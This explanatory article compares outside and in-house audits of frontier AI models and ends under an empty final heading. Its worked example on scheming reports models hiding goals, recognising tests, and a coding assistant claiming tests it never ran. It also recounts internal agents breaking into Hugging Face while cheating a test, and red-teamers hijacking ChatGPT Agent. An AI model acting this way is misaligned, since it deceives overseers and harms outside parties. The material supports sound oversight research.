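# Independent and public audits of AI models compared with audits by the labs' own staff

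## What an audit of an AI model is and who can carry one out

An audit of an AI model is a structured check of the model, or of its developer's safety practices, against a claim or a standard. The auditor then reports a conclusion. The models discussed here are the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable ones. When one of these companies releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the model and reports the company's tests of it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers have adopted such documents unevenly.

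An audit is internal if the developer's own employees carry it out, and third-party if the auditors neither work for the developer nor take its orders. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) reports that, as of early 2024, developers did most of the evaluation of proprietary and unreleased models in-house and disclosed their methods and results selectively. Employees can see nearly everything, while outsiders usually see much less. However, the developer gains from a favourable result, and outsiders may have no stake in it.

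### Evaluation, red-teaming, verification and audit

An evaluation is any activity that measures or characterises a model, or the organisation that runs it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the usual form, in which researchers give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some evaluations measure capabilities, such as hacking, and others look for problematic behaviour. An evaluation produces a measurement and does not require anyone to have made a claim beforehand.

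Red-teaming is a search for failures in which testers try to make a system misbehave, changing their approach as they learn. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an example. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer, and found two security holes. At first, the CAISI team thought the holes were useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI agent itself, a combination that a fixed list of tests would probably not have included. The combined attack worked about half the time.

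Verification means checking whether one specific claim is true, such as the amount of computing power reported for a training run. An audit can draw on all of these activities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, so that others can be confident that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard.

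Suppose a company promises not to release any model that can help a novice build a biological weapon. An evaluation measures how much the model helps. Red-teamers look for ways around the safeguards. Verification establishes that the company ran its tests before release and on the model it released. In an audit, the auditor combines these findings and reports whether the company kept its promise, and how sure the auditor is.

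Audits vary widely in how much certainty they can provide. Brundage and colleagues propose four grades, called AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest, a small team spends a few weeks with one system and accepts most of the company's statements without checking them; they loosely estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000. The highest would detect deliberate deception by the company, but they consider it infeasible today. They also acknowledge that some standards in other fields would not count the lowest grade as an audit. As of December 2025, they found that nobody was yet doing frontier AI auditing in their full sense, so much of what is called an audit is an evaluation with a report.

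### Who can do the checking

The lab's own staff can audit a model first, because they have it before anyone else does. Invited evaluators come next. These are outside organisations that test a model under an agreement with its developer. Some are paid contractors. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty leads the work. Others are unpaid. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and how they misbehave, accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. A company can withdraw this access, so being unpaid does not make an evaluator fully independent.

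An invited evaluator can also decline. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, keeps a running list called *Scheming research*. The list records a finding on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and, in February 2026, Apollo's refusal to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Embedded evaluators are invited evaluators who work inside the company. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI followed in November with four organisations, on terms critics consider narrower. An embedded evaluator can follow a model's development and look into the decisions behind its behaviour, whereas a pre-release tester typically receives a nearly finished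 model and reports how it performed.

Governments run their own institutes, such as CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). OpenAI's agreements with both are voluntary. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science works on common methods. Its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

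A researcher who has no agreement with the lab can still open an ordinary account, send a model thousands of planned questions and publish the answers. Most third-party evaluators are in roughly this position, since Brundage and colleagues found that only a select few get early or privileged access. A model's many ordinary users can also notice problems, and their complaints can give an auditor a reason to start an audit. A complaint is not itself an audit, because it has no method or standard behind it.

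### What each kind of access shows

A language model consists of weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. When someone types a question, the software combines the text with the weights to compute more numbers, called activations, and uses those to compute a probability for each possible next word. How much of this an auditor can see depends on their level of access. The table summarizes a comparison by Casper and colleagues.

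| Access | What the auditor gets | What it newly allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs, reads outputs | Test sets; attacks written by hand; automated attacks that use only outputs |
| Grey-box | Some internal signals too, such as word probabilities | Attacks that the probabilities guide |
| White-box | Weights and activations | Stronger automated attacks; study of internal computations; further training of the model |
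| "Outside-the-box" | Documents, code, training data, internal test results | Checks of the developer's methods and data; tests aimed at what the developer missed |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit of a model needs at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system. Black-box testing also suits AI well because an auditor who suspects discrimination can submit the same applicant to a model a thousand times, which would be hard to do with an employer's hiring process. But auditors can try only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so they find failures mostly where they thought to look. They also cannot test the product's components separately. If a dangerous question produces a refusal, they cannot tell from black-box access alone whether the model refused or a separate filter caught the question first.

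Different forms of grey-box access give testers different information. Word probabilities help them estimate how likely rare failures are. A refusal looks the same whether the chance of a harmful answer was one in ten thousand or one in a billion, and a tester who sees only outputs would need tens of thousands of attempts to tell the difference. Grey-box access can also include the chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. Ordinary interfaces often withhold it in its raw form.

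White-box access lets auditors use interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations to explain its behaviour. They can also fine-tune the model, which means giving it a short extra round of training. A model that refuses to explain how to make a pathogen may still contain the knowledge, and fine-tuning can remove the refusal and reveal the knowledge. Developers fear that the weights will be stolen, so Casper and colleagues describe an intermediate arrangement in which an auditor can run any procedure on the model but cannot copy it.

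Complete access to a model's weights does not reveal the model's history. Sources disagree on whether "white-box" access includes the training data. Brundage and colleagues include it, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that white-box access typically comes without it. The narrower sense is more useful because a company can easily grant access to the weights and withhold the training data. Access to records and staff also matters, because probing the model cannot settle a claim about the company's conduct, such as "we ran this test before release". When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, the company supplied existing internal materials, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees.

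Deeper access to models has mostly gone to insiders. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on AI audits in the European Union, assigns white-box access to first parties (the developers themselves) and possibly to second parties such as contractors. It also argues that third parties have found real problems with black-box access alone, and that such findings can build pressure for more access. Experiments have since tested how much each further level of access adds.

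### Released products, internal models and open weights

A released product is the easiest of a company's AI systems for outsiders to reach, but it is a poor guide to the others. It consists of a model together with filters, hidden instructions and tools, any of which the company can change without changing the model. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can therefore become misleading within days or weeks. They also describe "portfolio blindness", which arises because a company keeps many models at once, including research versions and versions for particular customers. An audit can correctly find that the flagship product is well controlled while the company runs a riskier system that the audit did not examine.

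Outside auditors can examine a company's internal-only models only if the company gives them access, and these can be more worrying than its public models. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026 were internal agents trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, so an audit of OpenAI's public products could have missed the danger. Outsiders have had some access to such models, as when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

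Auditors have almost no access problem with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. Any competent researcher can inspect the activations or fine-tune the model, and others can repeat the work on an identical copy. But people can also fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Auditors therefore have to consider what the model could do after someone has modified it. They may also still need the developer's cooperation, because the weights do not include a record of how the developer tested the model. Outside reviewers examined OpenAI's safety work for its open-weight model gpt-oss, for example.

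### A worked example: does this model pursue a goal that it hides?

Researchers say a model is scheming if it steers towards an outcome its developer did not intend and behaves differently when its inputs suggest that someone is checking. Scheming is hard for auditors to detect, because a model that hid its goal perfectly would give the same answers under test as a model without that goal.

A user can examine only their own conversations. They might notice that a coding assistant reported passing tests it had never run. That is worth reporting, but the user has little means of telling whether it was an error or concealment.

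A researcher with an ordinary account can test whether a model behaves differently when it is told nobody will check its work, by giving it the same task several hundred times, including that statement in half of the runs, and comparing the results. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, used a more elaborate scenario, in which four models acted as research assistants inside a simulated AI lab and the testers watched for sabotage of safety research. An outside researcher could build something similar, but models can often tell a test from real use. In a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, special training cut covert behaviour in two OpenAI models from around 13% to 0.4%. But the models frequently recognised in their written reasoning that they were under test, and this recognition lowered the rate, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions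 that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* holds that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how a system would behave in practice, which looks too strong for models that can recognise a test. A researcher who cannot read the raw reasoning may not learn that the model had done so.

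An embedded evaluator can go at the question from several sides. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the four claims that Apollo Research is to assess inside OpenAI:

- that training did not reward subversion
- that strong evaluations and red-teaming do not bring it out
- that models have not attempted it during internal use
- that the reasoning behind it would be detectable

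To check the first claim, an evaluator needs training data and records of how the company intervened in training. To check the third, they need records of what the monitoring systems flagged. An ordinary account gives access to none of these. The fourth claim is perhaps the weakest, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what it is computing. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* acknowledges that its results depend on being able to read and trust that reasoning, and says the field is unprepared for models that recognise tests and reason opaquely. An evaluator with white-box access could instead look for signs of a hidden goal in the model's activations. But Anthropic doesn't give METR's embedded staff customer data, so they might miss a model that misbehaved only with customers.

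An employee can examine all of that and also knows where to look. They can ask the colleague who designed a reward why they designed it that way, or read the internal discussion of an abandoned training run that was never written up. None of OpenAI's embedded assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). With enough computing power, an employee could also retrain a model without a batch of data suspected of causing a behaviour and see whether the behaviour went away. METR thinks outsiders running independent experiments should ideally have access to the codebase and infrastructure comparable to an employee's (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*,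 2026). But if an employee concludes that the model hides nothing, the public has only the company's word for it, and employees also lack a method that would reliably expose a well-hidden goal.

Outsiders could replace the labs' own auditors, check their work, or run separate tests alongside them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* lists three uses for outside assessment: confirming a lab's claims, adding methodological independence and supplementing the lab's expertise. Brundage and colleagues also want audits to complement internal safety work, not replace it. Both groups have a stake in the question, since the Forum is the labs' industry body and several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that evaluate labs. Whether outsiders should replace, check or work alongside the labs' auditors depends on what they have been able to find so far, what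 access they had and who paid for the work.

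## The arguments for outside audit and for audit by the lab's own staff

Even people who agree that outside audits should complement the labs' own audits disagree about how far anyone outside the labs should rely on the labs' results. They also disagree about how much outside auditors must see before their results deserve more trust.

### The case for outsiders

One argument for outside audit is that labs have a conflict of interest. A company loses money if an auditor finds its model unsafe, and people judge leniently when a harsh judgement would hurt their own interests, so the company should not have the last word on whether its model is safe. Transluce, a nonprofit lab that builds tools for inspecting AI systems, made this argument in its founding letter, writing that AI companies "cannot be the primary arbiters of their safety". Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly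 Accountable Frontier LLMs*, point to the tobacco companies, which concealed data showing that their products were harmful for about fifty years. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, give an example from AI. Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later became central to its product plans.

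One reply is that a company also loses money when a dangerous model gets out, so it has good reason to want honest results. That seems right, but it gives the company a reason to look for faults, not to publish them. The incentive is also weaker where the harm falls on people who are not customers. A better reply is that outsiders have conflicts of interest too. An evaluator may depend on the lab for fees or future access, and evidence from other industries suggests that auditors favour whoever chooses and pays them. The argument therefore supports auditors who are independent of the lab, and working for a different employer does not guarantee independence.

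Transluce planned to release its tools publicly, try them first on open-weight models, where anyone could repeat the analysis, and then work with labs and governments to bring internal assessments up to the same standard. A commenter on LessWrong objected that people will "Goodhart" any public metric, meaning they will optimise for the measure and neglect what it was supposed to measure. A lab could run an open tool on a hundred versions of a model and release the one that scored best. If the evaluator kept the test private and ran it as a service, they would at least know how many attempts the lab had made. Brundage and colleagues favour private test sets for a similar reason, and want companies to promise not to train on them. Private tests are harder to game, but other researchers cannot check them as easily.

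The second argument is that a lab's staff can have blind spots even when they are honest. A model can fail in more ways than one team can test, and people who built it together tend to share assumptions about where it will fail. A team with different methods should therefore find some of what the first team missed. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessment as protection against blind spots and self-confirmation. Brundage and colleagues cite research on groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away. Raji and colleagues add that internal auditors tend to look for what worries customers and regulators. For example, a company that sells prediction software to the police will pay more attention to police officers than to the people they stop.

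But outsiders can also have blind spots. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) warns that their methods vary in quality, and that few experts combine testing skill with deep knowledge of a field such as biology. Raji and colleagues describe a case from facial recognition, in which the US standards agency NIST regularly tested commercial systems but did not measure how their accuracy differed between demographic groups until 2019. For years, it therefore missed that the systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. NIST's independence from the vendors did not prevent this. An audit by the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, had drawn attention to the problem. The case is a stronger argument for having several auditors with different interests than for relying on any single outside body.

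The third argument is about credibility. Hospitals, insurers and investors cannot inspect a model, and a careless company can publish the same assurances as a careful one. They therefore learn little from a company's assurance, even when it is true. An opinion from someone with nothing to gain could help them tell the two companies apart. Brundage and colleagues think the lack of such opinions distorts the market, because careful developers pay for safety work while their rivals make similar claims without spending as much. If so, even a company with an excellent internal team has a reason to want outside auditors.

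However, an outside audit is only as credible as the auditors. The external auditors of Enron, an American energy company, failed to report its fraud. Anderljung and colleagues blame the auditors' lack of independence from management, their formulaic standards, and an oversight committee that lacked expertise and resources. An AI company could have all of these problems and still truthfully say that outsiders had audited it.

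### The case for staff

Staff know the system's history and where to look for faults, which outsiders need time to learn. The Frontier Model Forum gives this as a reason outside assessment cannot replace internal work. OpenAI's experience with its open-weight model gpt-oss supports the point. OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous an attacker could make the model by fine-tuning it. Finding out required large training runs and infrastructure that few organisations outside the major labs have, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results over several weeks instead of repeating the experiment. It adopted some of the changes they recommended and published its reasons for rejecting others.

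So outsiders without the lab's infrastructure can still improve its work, though in this case they relied on experiments that OpenAI had run. Outsiders can also learn a system by staying longer. According to Raji and colleagues, auditors who stay with one company gain expertise but tend to become more lenient towards it.

Staff are also faster. A company can change a model's filters or tools in a day, while an outside team has to agree a contract and arrange access before it can start. On this argument, only staff can check every change before it reaches users. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) likewise write in *Public vs Private Bodies* that internal auditors have resources available at once and know the particular product, though they have little independence. Brundage and colleagues reply that not everything changes quickly. They suggest reviewing a company's governance once or twice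 a year, reviewing training runs and releases as they happen, and using automated monitoring for whatever changes daily.

Anderljung and colleagues consider haste a danger, noting that a rushed certification contributed to the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX. They recommend at least six months of outside scrutiny before a leading model is released. OpenAI spent about that long evaluating GPT-4. A lab that releases a model every few months would find this hard to accept, and it would have to give outsiders access to several unfinished models at once.

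Security is another argument for audit by the lab's own staff. A model's weights are valuable, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its safeguards. Every additional person with access could leak them, and a leak can't be reversed. Anderljung and colleagues, who want more outside scrutiny, accept this argument and add that knowledge of the training methods alone could help someone build a similar model. An auditor who works for several labs might also carry trade secrets from one to another.

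Companies planning a merger often manage these risks with a "clean team", a small group that sees the confidential data but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. AI auditors could similarly work on the lab's premises or on computers that the lab monitors. Software can also let auditors test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. The nonprofit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, though only on small systems that were not in real use. Excluding outsiders does not make a lab secure, either. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken research from at least two leading AI companies, so an outside security audit might prevent more leaks than it causes.

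An audit report that details how a model helps with a pathogen, or how to get past its filters, is partly a set of instructions, so perhaps fewer people should handle it. The Frontier Model Forum raises this concern about documents that describe safeguards, and Brundage and colleagues raise it about test questions and answer keys in biology. But this is mainly an argument about what to publish. The auditor could give the full report to the company's board, and in some cases to a regulator, while the public receives a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. Lab staff are also not always the best people to handle such material. Anderljung and colleagues point out that only a few government bodies may have the necessary expertise in biological weapons.

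The last argument is that a weak outside audit can be worse than none. Many readers take "audited" to mean "safe", and a weak audit will pass most models, so people may trust a dangerous model more than they would have without the audit. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini warn in *Who Audits the Auditors?* that without clear standards, claims that a product has been audited are difficult to verify and may make harm worse. Raji and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that advertised perfect accuracy under a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union, while facing legal action over how it had collected images of people's faces. The argument applies to internal audits too, since readers are even less able to check those. Most of the researchers who make it want stronger outside audits.

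### The companies' own position

The companies say they want both. The Frontier Model Forum says outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal safety processes. It suggests that outsiders may only need to confirm selected results for a model far from any danger threshold, but might also apply their own methods to a model closer to one. The developer decides when and how deeply to involve them, and gives them the minimum information they need. The Forum also says internal assessors could do some of this open-ended testing if they were independent enough of the teams whose work they checked. Brundage and colleagues disagree, saying that no internal audit department is independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance by itself.

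Outsiders can complement a lab's own audits by looking for more faults or by telling the public about more of them. OpenAI has published extracts from its contracts with outside testers, which let them use their work for research and academic publication only after OpenAI approves it in writing. Results from a model are also confidential until the model is released. OpenAI says it reviews reports for confidentiality and accuracy, and it has approved reports from METR, Apollo Research and the security company Irregular. But the published clause does not limit refusals to those grounds. Under such terms, outsiders could add a great deal to a lab's testing but much less to what the public knows.

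### Finding a fault and publishing it

A hypothetical example shows the difference between finding a fault and disclosing it. Suppose a model has a serious fault. The lab's staff have an 80% chance of finding it, and the company publishes half of what they find, so the public has a 40% chance of learning of the fault. Outsiders have less access and only a 30% chance of finding it, but they publish 90% of what they find, so the public has a 27% chance of learning of it from them.

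If the two searches are independent, both teams miss the fault with probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, so the chance that at least one team finds it rises from 0.80 to 0.86. The public remains unaware only if neither team publishes, which has probability 0.60 × 0.73, or about 0.44. The chance that the public learns of the fault therefore rises from 0.40 to about 0.56.

Now suppose that outsiders find only faults that the staff also find. Detection stays at 0.80, but the public is more likely to hear of a fault than if the staff worked alone. With probability 0.3 both teams know of the fault, and the public then hears of it 95% of the time. With probability 0.5 only the staff know, and the public hears of it half the time. The probability that the public hears of the fault is therefore 0.285 + 0.25, or about 0.54.

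| Arrangement | Someone finds the fault | The public learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff only | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Staff and outsiders, independent searches | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| Outsiders find only what staff find | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Independent searches, but the company approves only what it would have published itself | 0.86 | 0.43 |

The last row shows that if the company can veto publication, outsiders help the lab exactly as much as before, but nearly all of the public's gain disappears. The public also gains less from outsiders when the company is less secretive. If the company published everything its staff found, outsiders who found nothing new would add nothing. A company may also decide to disclose a fault first if it knows someone else has found it, an effect that the example leaves out and that probably favours outsiders.

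We can use the same numbers to calculate how much a reader learns when no fault is reported. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 50% chance that the fault exists, and nobody reports faults that don't exist. If the company always published what its staff found, hearing nothing from it would lower the reader's estimate to about 17%. Because the company publishes only half of what they find, hearing nothing lowers the estimate only to 38%. Outsiders therefore lose much of the benefit of a strong internal audit because they can't rely on the company to report bad news. Hearing nothing from the outside auditors lowers the estimate even less, to 42%, because they would probably have missed the fault. A reader who took their silence to mean that the fault didn't exist would be making the mistake that critics of weak audits fear.

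### Who should control an audit, and who should do it

Several groups have designed institutions to make outside audits competent and independent. Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit systems in other fields, from children's toys to nursing homes. Every third-party system gave auditors some access to confidential information. Wherever a company could choose and pay its own third-party auditor, the auditor had to be accredited. Their main warning is that an outside audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from an internal one if the company selects and pays the auditor, sets the scope and the access, and faces few consequences.

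Their remedy begins with a national system for reporting incidents, so that auditors could use complaints from the public to decide where to look. An oversight board would certify auditors, set standards and discipline those who broke them. A regulator or accreditation body might choose the auditor, or a central fund might pay. Auditors would also need legal protection, since some companies have used anti-hacking laws and civil suits to stop outsiders from gathering data, according to *Radical Proposal*, an article on Raji's ideas from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI.

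Anderljung and colleagues apply similar thinking to large language models. They set out six requirements, called ASPIRE: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to the risk, independence, resources and expertise. For an audit to be independent, the developer has to give up some control over who the auditors are, how they are paid, what questions they ask, what methods they use, what they can see, and what happens to the results. A developer that controls access alone can still effectively veto the audit.

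They use "searching attitude" to mean that auditors should look for dangers nobody has listed. Volkswagen designed cars that met emissions limits only during official tests, and an AI developer could game a fixed set of tests in a similar way. They suggest having several teams compete and paying more to those that expose flaws. Raji and colleagues instead want precisely defined audits, which would ask whether an advertising platform breaks a particular housing law rather than whether it is biased. Precise audits give regulators answers they can enforce, but a broader search is better suited to dangers nobody has imagined yet, because nobody can write a precise question about them.

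Stein and colleagues ask whether governments or private firms should carry out audits. They studied nine audit regimes, mostly American, and divided each audit into three stages: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. Public bodies tended to do more when the potential harm to others was high, the risks were uncertain, checking was expensive or the information was sensitive. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved at all three stages. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only oversee the auditors.

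For AI, the study recommends that public bodies take a direct part in grey-box and white-box tests for the most serious risks. Private auditors could handle governance, security and black-box tests under public oversight. A large jurisdiction such as the United States might need hundreds of public employees for this. The study shows which kinds of auditors governments have chosen, but it does not measure how well the audits work.

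Brundage and colleagues would leave most audits to private auditors, including nonprofits. They doubt that governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology, and do not want one institution to hold too much power over AI. The government's role would be to approve standards and back an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body the United States created after Enron to oversee financial auditors. The two proposals overlap on governance and security audits. They differ most over the deepest tests of the most dangerous capabilities, where the case for public auditors looks strongest because the information is so sensitive.

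### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues also address false assurance. They want every audit report to state its AI Assurance Level (AAL), so that readers know what the auditors could have missed. The costs below are their very uncertain estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors get | What they could catch | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of one system, with word probabilities, chain of thought and filters they can switch off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; practices that differ from the documents |
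| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; decision records; interviews across departments | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; compromised hardware |
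| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; unannounced inspections by several separate teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks |

Suppose a company says it tests every model for hacking ability before release. At AAL-1, auditors spend a few weeks testing one system and report that they found no evidence of serious hacking ability. They accept most of the company's account of its own procedures. At AAL-2, they rerun a sample of the company's tests, check the release records, and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. At AAL-3, they also track the company's computing power to establish that it has not trained a major model without telling them. At AAL-4, their conclusion should hold even if the company is trying to cheat. Brundage and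 colleagues have this level in mind for agreements between rival states such as the United States and China.

The rules for auditors also become stricter at higher levels. A single small team can carry out an AAL-1 audit if it discloses its conflicts of interest. AAL-2 auditors would need accreditation and a waiting period between working for a lab and auditing it. From AAL-3 up, someone other than the audited company must fund the audit.

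In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They counted METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first audits at AAL-1. They thought AAL-2 was achievable by mid-2026, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible in 2027 if investment began soon. The levels classify audits by access, time and method, but experiments are needed to establish how many more faults an AAL-2 audit would find than an AAL-1 audit.

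### Why audit the organisation as well as the model

A model is only one source of risk in an AI company. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for examining one part and drawing a conclusion about the whole. One form is portfolio blindness, which means overlooking a company's other models. Another is assuming that components that are safe separately are also safe together. A model that refuses a harmful request in a single conversation may still contribute to the same harm when software splits the task into innocent-looking steps. A company may also protect its public product well but store the weights carelessly, so a thief who steals them can avoid every safeguard the auditors tested.

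They therefore want auditors to examine the company's models and software, its computing hardware, and its governance. Hardware matters partly because unexplained computing use may point to a model the auditors have not seen. Governance includes who can approve a release, how the company responds to incidents, and whether staff feel pressure to cut corners. Knowing about governance also helps auditors decide how far to trust the company's documents, since they can ask who wrote a safety report and what that person stood to lose by writing a different one.

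Much of the evidence in an audit of the whole organisation consists of documents and interviews, which the company can prepare, and auditors may check that procedures exist without learning whether they work. Financial auditing has struggled with this for decades. Organisational evidence also makes outsiders depend more on the company's honesty than testing the model does. Even at AAL-2, auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. They could drop most of that assumption only at AAL-3, which Brundage and colleagues considered at least very difficult when they wrote.

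## Experiments and records on who pays the auditor

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, in finance as well as in AI. The best evidence that it matters who pays comes from factories in India, where researchers changed how auditors were paid and then checked the auditors' reports against new measurements.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The state of Gujarat has required audits of heavily polluting factories since 1996. Each factory hires an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the pollution and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the safeguards the system already had. An audit team could take at most 15 factories a year, an audit firm could keep the same factory for at most three consecutive years, and the regulator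 could disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Even so, auditors and factories said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Proper sampling and laboratory work at a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost about $800. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers worked with the regulator on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They put a random half of the plants under a new system for 2009 and 2010 and left the rest under the old one. In the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched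 the repeat measurements. The most accurate half received about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, but the researchers found that only 41% were. Auditors tended to report figures slightly below the limit, perhaps because a wide margin would have looked suspicious.

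| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings that back-checks put there | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The new system therefore removed most of the false reporting. Some firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the fund paid them than when the factory did. The improvement therefore did not come from attracting more honest auditors.

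Plants under the new system also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Water pollution accounted for most of the difference, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group explain part of the average, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the worst polluters made nearly all the reductions. They faced the greatest risk of severe punishment if auditors reported honestly. The regulator took its harshest measures, such as closure warnings and cutting off electricity, in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it exceeded the limit by less than half.

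The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't establish how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. Without back-checks, auditors could take a higher fee and carry on as before. Even if a central fund paid the auditors, a factory could still look for a lenient one unless auditors were assigned at random.

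### Auditors who believe their own reports

In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue that financial auditors only exceptionally report something they know is false, and that unconscious bias is far more common. Their theory, which is based on other people's research, is that people who want to reach a conclusion notice the evidence for it and examine contrary evidence more harshly, even when they are trying to be fair.

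This can build up over years. An auditor might let a borderline accounting practice pass. If the client goes a little further the next year, objecting would mean admitting that the first decision was wrong. After a few more years the auditor may be helping to hide a fraud. The threat of a lawsuit does little to stop this, because objecting would anger the client immediately, while a lawsuit would come much later, if at all.

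People are also more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. This could matter for AI, where outsiders sometimes review a report the lab wrote, as METR did with Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. If the theory is right, these reviewers are more prone to bias than evaluators who run their own tests and write their own conclusions.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested part of the theory in experiments reported in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*. Participants' judgements shifted towards the side they were affiliated with, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgements matched their public statements, so they seem to have believed what they said.

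The evidence on practising auditors is more mixed. Companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report, and several studies found that audits got worse the longer an auditor stayed with a client. But studies disagree about whether large consulting fees bias auditors, and Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they have only indirect evidence that the client's power to hire and fire auditors lowers audit quality. The accounting scholar Mark Nelson replied that reformers should collect more data first. In *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006), Bazerman, Moore and colleagues answered that doing nothing was the greater risk.

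Credit ratings may be a closer parallel to AI audits than pollution audits or financial audits are, since a rating is a forecast of risk. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies, one paid by companies and the other by investors, that rated the same companies. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. This is a correlation, but we would expect it if the money influenced the ratings.

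### When it pays to report a fault

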